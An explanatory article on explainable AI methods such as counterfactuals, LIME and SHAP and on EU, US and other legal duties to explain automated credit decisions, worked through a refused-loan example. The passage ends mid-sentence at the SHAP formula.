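# Explainable AI methods and legal transparency requirements

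## A refused loan and the main ways to explain it

Explainable AI is research into methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most where a computed score decides or helps decide whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance policy. Laws in the European Union, the United States and several other jurisdictions require organisations to explain some of these decisions but mostly leave the choice of method open. The methods differ a good deal in what a person can learn from them.

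The field's vocabulary is unsettled. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it got there. According to the paper, the US standards agency NIST reverses the two meanings. It is safer to ask exactly what someone is explaining, and to whom, than to rely on either label.

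### From inputs to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. It can't observe that in advance, so it relies on facts it can record, such as income and existing debt. Researchers call these inputs, or features. A model is a rule that turns the inputs into a number, called the score, and the lender compares the score with a threshold to approve or refuse the loan.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income in thousands of euros, subtracting their debt as a percentage of income, and adding 5 points for each year in their current job. It subtracts another 10 points if debt exceeds 35% of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than three years. It approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has debt equal to 40% of her income, and has spent two years in her job.

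| Part of the formula | The applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × income in thousands of euros | 30 | +60 |
| Minus debt as a percentage of income | 40 | −40 |
| 5 × years in the present job | 2 | +10 |
| Minus 10 if debt is over 35% and the job under 3 years | both hold | −10 |
| Score | | 20 |

She falls 40 points short and the lender refuses the loan.

The threshold is a choice about risk, because wherever the lender sets it, some people who would have repaid will be refused and some who will default will get a loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate this choice from two other things the decision depends on: the lender's data about the applicant, which may be wrong, and the model, which is only an estimate from past cases. An applicant may dispute any of the three.

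Anyone can redo the sum in the table by hand. Lenders that use machine learning often cannot offer a calculation that people can check this way. In machine learning, a program adjusts a model until its outputs fit the records of past loans, and the result may consist of hundreds of decision trees or a large neural network. Such a model is opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output by reading it. The lender can instead offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. Because the procedure is separate from the model, the explanation can be wrong about the model. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build readable equivalents of many modern systems, including language models.

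### One decision or the whole model

The table is what researchers call a local explanation, which explains a single decision. The formula is a global explanation, which explains the model's overall behaviour, because it applies to every applicant the lender scores.

The distinction hardly matters for a formula this short, because anyone who has it can work out any case, but it matters a great deal for an opaque model. The refused applicant might receive an accurate account of her own 20 points and still not know how the model treats people whose debt is 34%. A global summary can mislead about individual cases. "Income counts most" may be true across all applicants, but it omits the 10-point penalty that matters to someone with an income of 45,000 euros, debt of 40% and two years in the job, who scores 50 and would otherwise have reached 60.

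Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think global explanations matter mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes nearly the same division, but groups the people who operate a system with the customers because they also deal with one case at a time.

### What each method would offer the applicant

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The applicant might learn how much her income, her debt and her two years in the job each raised or lowered her score relative to an average applicant's. The method has to divide the 10-point penalty somehow between her debt and her short time in the job, since neither triggers it alone.

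A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Several are true here. With everything else unchanged, the lender would have approved the applicant if she had an income of 50,000 euros, debt of 10% of income, or eight years in her job. But "everything else unchanged" is a strong condition, because a higher income lowers the debt percentage unless she also owes more. Her debt of 40% amounts to 12,000 euros. If she earned 40,000 euros and still owed 12,000, her debt would fall to 30% of income, the penalty would disappear and she would score exactly 60.

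People also infer more from a counterfactual than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will assume that a larger balance would also do, and that the advice will still hold when she has finished saving and is two years older. Such assumptions are sound under the formula above, because more income, less debt or more time in the job never lowers a score. They can fail under a complex model, and she cannot tell which kind of model her bank uses.

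Concept-based models compute their predictions from properties that people can name, or have their predictions explained in terms of such properties. A lender's model might first use the raw records to rate the applicant on "secure employment" and "heavy debt burden", then compute the score from those ratings. The applicant would learn that her employment was rated insecure, which she may be better able to dispute than a coefficient.

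A model interpretable by design, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree, is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Here the lender would hand over the table. Germany has a real counterpart. In March 2026 Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported that the credit bureau SCHUFA was replacing its basic score with one that consumers can calculate themselves. According to SCHUFA, the new score adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) nevertheless describes complaints from people whose rating fell although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed, and one of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Complaints come from dissatisfied people, so they cannot show how common this reaction is, but they do illustrate a limit of scorecards. The points show how a total is reached, but not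 why each criterion is worth the points it is.

A language model would write the applicant a paragraph, perhaps saying that her income is modest for her obligations and her job is still new. That would fit the facts of her case but might not describe the calculation behind the refusal. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examined how language models explain another model's credit predictions. It reports generally low agreement with the credit model's own ranking of inputs when the language model did not receive that ranking, and recommends using language models to put such rankings into words rather than to produce them. A language model can also score the applicant itself and then give reasons for its score. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares such reasons with the measured influence of each input.

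How the applicant can use these explanations depends on whether the refusal was correct. Suppose the counterfactual is that she would have got the loan with eight years in the job, and the lender's file shows two. If the file is correct, she could get the loan by staying six more years, other things equal. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future, taking the present one as valid. But if she has already worked there for eight years, and the file shows two because her contract changed, the same counterfactual helps her show that the refusal was a mistake. Contestability is a person's ability to get a decision already made reviewed and reversed because it was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it through the information a person can use "as a basis" for demanding reversal, a phrase chosen because information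 is of little use without legal safeguards behind it.

### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can name a factor that had no influence, as the lender's letter would if it blamed too many recent credit applications, which the formula does not contain. It can also leave out a factor that did, as a letter that mentioned only income would.

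The penalty is a harder case. Suppose the lender writes that having debt of 40% rather than 30% lowered the applicant's score by 20 points. This is correct for her, because she would have scored 40 with debt of 30%. But for someone with the same income and five years in the job, the same difference in debt lowers the score by only 10 points. Whether the lender's statement is a faithful account of the model therefore depends on which comparisons one allows.

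Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the difficulty is general. They compare three established tests. The first checks whether an explanation's numbers predict how the score moves when the inputs change. The second keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays about the same. The third deletes those inputs and checks whether the output changes sharply. Any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that whoever picks a test has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that US law requires a lender to give when it refuses credit.

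An explanation method is stable if similar cases, or repeated runs on one case, get similar explanations. Some methods rely on random sampling, so a lender could run one twice on the same applicant and find income listed first one time and debt the next, which would give the applicant good reason to trust neither list. Stability is undesirable, however, where the model's own score jumps. Lowering the applicant's debt from 36% to 35% would raise her score from 24 to 35, and an explanation that stayed the same despite that jump would misdescribe the formula. Sovrano and colleagues therefore ask only that explanations not be *overly* sensitive to small or irrelevant changes.

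### Four audiences

A person refused a loan wants to know what to do next, or whether the lender made a mistake. A short reason may be true but not help with either question. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told "insufficient credit history" but can't check the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

In the EU's AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses a system under its own authority, here the lender. Its staff need to know when to distrust a score. A loan officer might reasonably overrule the penalty for short jobs when an applicant changed jobs last month for twice the pay, but only if the officer can see that the penalty applied. An auditor or public authority may want to find out whether the penalty falls mainly on young people, which it could not learn from a letter to a single applicant.

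A court reviews one past decision that two parties dispute. It needs some assurance that the stated reasons are the ones the model used, and evidence that the other side's expert can test. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) observe in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that building such a case can require access to proprietary information about the algorithm and its data, which the party being sued controls. They also cite research in which judges did not find counterfactual explanations intuitive.

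One explanation rarely serves all four audiences, partly because they need different amounts of detail. Documentation thorough enough for an auditor would overwhelm an applicant. Their interests can also conflict. Mansi and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to the people who make decisions but little incentive to do so for the people affected by them, since what helps an applicant challenge a refusal may hurt the lender. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that most existing requirements on explaining models in financial regulation do not distinguish between audiences.

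### Kinds of evidence

Legal texts and rulings define an organisation's duties and to whom it has them. They seldom name an explanation method, so they cannot establish that any particular one is good enough.

Computational tests apply a method to a model and measure the result, for instance by deleting the inputs that the method ranked highest. They are easy to run and repeat, and they can show that a method is unfaithful or unstable. A good result is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on the test used, and no such test can establish that a person understood the explanation. Mathematical proofs are more general, because they hold for every model that meets their assumptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that several popular explanations of single decisions give no information about a model's other predictions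 if the model may be arbitrarily complex, but become informative once the model is known to be simple enough. The proof does not settle whether a given lender's model is simple enough, which is a question of fact.

Experiments can measure whether people predict, challenge or act on decisions better when they are given an explanation. Participants who judge invented loans have little at stake, which limits how far the results apply to real refusals. Such experiments are also scarce in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 56% of the papers reported a test of faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is too wide to be the result of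 classification errors.

Researchers who observe systems in use can study the letters that real people receive about decisions that affect them. But they usually cannot inspect the model, so they cannot tell whether the reasons in a letter were the true ones. Expert assessment can address questions that nobody has tested, such as which method comes closest to satisfying a particular article of a law, but it relies on judgement. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, and combined the ratings into compliance scores for the AI Act. They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

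## What laws and courts ask of an explanation

Much of the legal argument in Europe about explaining automated decisions concerns one phrase in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For certain automated decisions, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It defines neither "meaningful" nor "logic", and the EU's highest court did not rule on what the phrase requires until almost seven years after the regulation began to apply in May 2018.

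### The GDPR's duties

The phrase occurs in Articles 13, 14 and 15, which all place the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 13 requires the controller to provide the information when it collects data directly from a person. If the data come from elsewhere, for instance when a lender buys a file from a credit bureau, Article 14 gives the controller a month at most. Under Article 15 the person can ask for the information at any time, and the controller normally has a month to reply. Article 12 requires all of this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

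These duties depend on Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. A controller relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

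The word "solely" considerably limits the scope of Article 22. If a loan officer looks at the refused applicant's score of 20 and makes up her own mind, the refusal probably falls outside the article. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the officer must have real authority to change the outcome, so a routine signature is not enough to exempt the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require controllers to provide information about the logic "at least" in Article 22 cases, which leaves open whether they must sometimes provide it in other cases.

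### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies, and until December 2023 it was unclear who had to explain them. A German lender had refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

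The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. In case C-634/21, the CJEU held that it was if the client "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases.

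The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's reading mainly because it would have left a gap. The lender made the formal decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but under its reading it owed no explanation. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the scoring company, which has the information.

How strongly a lender must rely on a score depends on the facts of each case. A bureau whose score is one of many inputs to a lender's own model could still argue that it makes no decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, points out that the judgment also left open how much a controller must tell data subjects.

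### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the procedure actually applied

The answer came from a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had produced a negative result, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. When CK asked for an explanation, the information she received indicated that her credit was good.

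According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court found in a final decision that the company had broken the GDPR by not giving meaningful information about the logic, or at least by not sufficiently explaining why it couldn't. CK then tried to enforce that decision. The Vienna court handling the enforcement did not know exactly what to order, so it asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

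The CJEU held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The word "actually" mattered in this case because the profile that CK received did not match the refusal. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the controller must also explain any discrepancy between the profile used and the profile disclosed. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would therefore not be enough.

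Handing over the algorithm does not meet the duty either, since an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the CJEU also suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

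That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so companies looking for a safe method will be drawn to it. But the CJEU left it to the national court to judge whether such information would be enough in the case before it, and did not say which changes to report or how many. The lender in the running example could truthfully tell the applicant only that eight years in her job would have been enough, and she would learn nothing about her debt. A credit bureau can work out how different data would change its score, but it cannot say when the decision would change unless it knows the client's threshold.

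The objection to algorithms may also be weaker against a simple model, because the CJEU had complex formulas in mind. The points table from the running example is short, and a lender could argue that the table, filled in with the applicant's figures, is already the concise explanation the CJEU requires. No court has settled this.

### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both cited trade secrets, and Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access where disclosure would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

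The person may therefore receive less information than the judge. Disclosure to an authority or a court at least lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the method behind it, but only if the person brings a complaint, the company claims secrecy and the authority has staff who can understand the model. The judgment does not require companies to have their explanations checked routinely.

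### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) made the best-known case against it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Only Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions an explanation "of the decision reached". Recitals help courts to interpret a law but create no duties, and Article 22 does not list explanation among its safeguards. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 usually precede any decision, so they can describe only how a system works in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, Wachter and colleagues concluded that it too requires only a general description.

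In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that information is meaningful if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general description of a scoring system would often not help them do that.

The CJEU read Article 15 much as Selbst and Powles did, as a right to an explanation of the procedure applied to the person's own data, partly so that the person can challenge the decision. People who ask therefore have a right to an explanation. It remains disputed whether a controller must volunteer one after a refusal, and how much it must explain when a human makes the final decision. An explanation of the procedure may also leave out the main reason for a decision. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant which of her data it used and how each item affects a score, without telling her that debt mattered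 most in her case.

### The AI Act: documents, instructions and Article 86

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems whether or not they process personal data. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, says the rules are needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and sorting job applications, and Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

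Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and serve people other than the applicant. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date for the authorities. Under Annex IV, it must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how relevant its parameters are. An auditor could learn a lot about a scoring model from this documentation, but nothing about why a particular applicant was refused.

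Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer here is the lender. The system's instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help to explain an output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it. The act does not require any particular tool or define how much transparency is sufficient.

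The applicant herself can turn to Article 86, which gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right applies when a decision is based on output from an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes the right to an explanation as the only right the act gives the people affected.

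Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a loan officer's involvement does not remove the right. It is less clear how much the officer may contribute. The article covers any decision "on the basis of" the output, while Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. It is also unclear what the bank must explain. "The main elements of the decision" could mean the inputs that lowered the applicant's score, or only the considerations that the bank weighed, of which the score was one. On the narrower reading, the bank could reply that a model rated the applicant a high risk and that an officer agreed. These questions are unsettled enough that a legal opinion on the Austrian social ministry's website, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, devotes 60 pages to the article.

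Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The GDPR will usually provide it for a fully automated credit refusal, so Article 86 is most useful when a person makes the decision with a model's help, as recruiters often do.

### Which dates the 2026 Omnibus moved

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of it.

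| AI Act provisions | Original start | Start since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 11, 13 and 14, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 11, 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general start date still applies to it (Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the date in the amended wording). Formally, people have been able to demand these explanations since August 2026.

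Two other provisions make it doubtful that they can. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, but Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk under that rule until December 2027, so the right does not yet apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed the right when they rewrote the dates but did not.

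The bank has another argument in the amended Article 111. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed chapter starts to apply, the act binds "operators", which include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a bank that bought its scoring system in 2025 would owe no explanation under Article 86 until someone redesigned the system after 2 December 2027. Recital 39 of the amending regulation suggests a narrower purpose, since it describes the rule as a grace period that gives providers time. But the wording of Article 111 favours the bank, and neither that article nor Article 113 resolves the point. Operators of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

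Providers will also find little official guidance on what an adequate explanation looks like. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, so in practice standards matter more than the act's general wording. In July 2026 the European Union's legislators gave the late arrival of standards and guidance as a main reason for the postponement. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on the duties in Article 50. Article 50 is about telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at synthetic content, not about explaining decisions. The amended act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the provisions on documentation, transparency and oversight, but that requirement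 does not cover Article 86.

The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on the GDPR are more specific. They advise controllers to find simple ways to tell people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used, and warn that complexity is no excuse for failing to inform them.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus, on data law, that would amend the GDPR. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which controllers may make fully automated decisions. It would also clarify that automating a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

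Member states had little enthusiasm for this change. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change to Article 22 appeared to be gone from their first compromise text. A June presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no amendment to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments then in the text. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree, the original wording of Article 22 and both CJEU rulings continue to apply.

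### Consumer credit since November 2026

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, may be the most useful EU provision for a refused borrower. It covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if they do not rely solely on it, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by adding an officer. The consumer can demand human intervention from the lender, which includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer can also express their view and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision.

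The directive links the explanation to a remedy more closely than the GDPR and the AI Act do. An applicant whose file understates her time in the job can ask how the lender assessed her, discover the error, and request a review from the same lender. The directive doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be accurate, but a review based on a false one would achieve little. It mostly covers consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages. Because it is addressed to member states, a consumer relies on the national law that implements it. If her country is late in implementing it, she generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private bank.

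### United States: reasons for refusing credit

US credit law is older and more concrete. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. These rules have no "solely automated" condition like the GDPR's, so they apply whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

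Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a decision against an applicant, and it explicitly rules out some answers, such as saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, if the age of a car was a reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score, normally with up to four factors that lowered it.

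The commentary describes how to choose reasons from a scorecard. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the passing mark. It may also use any method that gives substantially similar results to either comparison. The choice of method can change the reasons given in the letter. Suppose the averages in the running example were as follows, leaving the 10-point penalty aside.

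| Factor | The applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Debt | −40 | −20 | −30 |
| Years in job | 10 | 25 | 10 |

She falls furthest behind all applicants on debt, by 20 points, and then on years in the job, by 15, but compared with those who just passed, she falls furthest behind on income, by 20 points, and loses no points for her years in the job. Regulation B permits both letters, and both are correct about the formula. The commentary was plainly written for scorecards in which each factor earns its own points, because it gives no rule for a penalty triggered by the combination of debt and a short time in the job.

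In 2022 the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The Bureau based this position on the regulation, which makes no exception for complex models.

### Colorado and California

Two states have tried to go beyond credit. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 that covered decisions about jobs, housing, insurance, lending and other important matters. The original version required a deployer to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the AI system contributed, and to offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 so that they could revise the act during the 2026 session, so what companies must do today may differ from the 2024 wording.

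California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. On request, a business must explain the technology's logic well enough for a consumer to understand how it processed their data to produce an output about them. The business must also say how it used that output in its decision. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they protect trade secrets. They also exempt personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so most Californians who are refused credit by a bank will still depend on Regulation B.

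### The United Kingdom and other countries

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most significant automated decisions as long as organisations give people information about them and let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act does not specify what the information must contain. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but are not bound by it.

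French law has some of the most exact wording in force anywhere, but it applies only to public bodies. A person subject to an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask for the data processed, the parameters and, where appropriate, how the parameters were weighted in their case. Quebec's private-sector privacy law is nearly as exact. For fully automated decisions, it entitles people to the reasons and "the principal factors and parameters" that led to the result.

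Brazil requires companies to provide clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, but lets them withhold commercial secrets. If a company withholds information for this reason, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. China and South Korea also give people the right to demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

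### Five legal tests

These texts use different words, but their demands overlap enough to state as five tests that an explanation may have to pass.

An explanation must be **true to the model**. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" and the US commentary's "actually considered" both rule out a plausible account of how such decisions are usually made. It must be **specific to the case**, because a description of the system does not give the principal reasons for one refusal or show how one person's data was processed. It must be **understandable** to the person who receives it, so the algorithm alone is not enough. It must be **usable for a challenge**, because the CJEU ties the right of access to the right to contest, and Recital 171 of the AI Act describes the explanation as a basis for exercising rights. Finally, it must be **checkable by others**, such as an authority or a court, which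 can compare it with the model or its documentation.

No single duty clearly imposes all five.

| Duty | True to the model | Specific to the case | Understandable | Usable for a challenge | Checkable by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Implied | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Not stated |
| GDPR Article 15, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes | Yes, extent disputed | Yes | Yes | If the company pleads secrecy |
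| AI Act Article 11 and Annex IV | Yes | No | To authorities | No | Yes |
| AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | Implied | Yes, for each output | To the deployer's staff | By staff, who can override | Not stated |
| AI Act Article 86 | Not stated | Yes, extent disputed | Yes | In a recital only | Not stated |
| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| US Regulation B | Yes | Yes | In form, less so in content | Not stated | Through records |

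"Implied" means that the duty would make little sense if the explanation could be false. Article 14, for example, requires staff to interpret outputs correctly, which they cannot do from a false account. "Not stated" means that a person given a false explanation would have to rely on general rules on fairness and deception, which still apply. The entry for records under Regulation B reflects a duty to keep applications and the stated reasons for 25 months. An examiner can use these records to see what the lender told an applicant, but needs access to the model to check whether it was true.

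The largest gaps are in checking explanations. The documents that authorities get under Article 11 describe the model but don't include individual explanations, and nobody has to compare them with the explanations that individuals get under Article 86. The tests can also conflict. The most accurate account of the refused applicant's score includes the 10-point penalty, but a lender could omit it to make its letter easier to read. These texts don't specify how much accuracy the lender may give up for readability.

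## Feature attribution: how SHAP and LIME work and how they fare in tests

US credit law requires lenders to provide a short list of the factors that counted most against an applicant. Such a list looks easy to automate. Feature attribution can produce one for any model, because a lender can sort the inputs by their contributions and report the top few. The two best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017).

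### LIME: a simple formula fitted around one case

LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply for cases close to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which requires the ability to run the model but no access to its inner workings. For the refused applicant, it would work as follows.

1. Copy her file several thousand times, change her income, debt and time in the job at random in each copy, and run the model on all the copies.
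2. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real file.
3. Fit a linear formula to the copies' scores, so that errors on close copies count most. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME finds the linear formula *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the real file, *z* an altered copy, *D* the distance between them and *σ* the width of the neighbourhood. A cap on the number of inputs in *g* keeps the explanation short.

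The width of the neighbourhood can change LIME's explanation. If every copy is close to the applicant, they all have debt above 35% and less than three years in the job, so they all incur the 10-point penalty. LIME then recovers the formula's basic rates, minus 1 for each point of debt and plus 5 for each year, and the penalty becomes part of the constant. In a wider neighbourhood, some copies escape the penalty. For example, four equally weighted copies could share her income and cover each combination of 30% or 40% debt and two or six years in the job. The best linear fit to these copies subtracts 1.5 for each point of debt and adds 6.25 for each year. It gives the applicant 22.5 points instead of her true 20, because no linear formula can reproduce a penalty that applies only when two conditions are both met.

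LIME was originally meant to help developers, and it has a good record in that role. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. It showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them atheist. A developer can confirm such a finding in the data within minutes, so the explanation only has to identify something worth checking.

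The same researchers later replaced the linear formula with a rule, called an anchor. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines a rule's precision as the share of altered copies meeting its conditions that get the same decision as the real case, and its coverage as the share of all copies that meet the conditions. The algorithm adds conditions until precision reaches a target, often 95%, and then picks the qualifying rule with the widest coverage. "Income of 30,000 euros and two years in the job" would be an anchor for the applicant if at least 95% of the copies meeting both conditions had debt above 10%, since the lender refuses all of those. She would learn what was enough to get her refused, but not that very low debt would have got her approved. Anchors can also become narrow. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found relatively high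 coverage on simple models but not on a more complex one.

### SHAP: dividing the gap between two applicants

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models by treating the inputs as the members. In its simplest form, SHAP starts from a reference applicant, changes her values into the refused applicant's one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. The result can depend on the order of the steps, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The contribution of input *i* is

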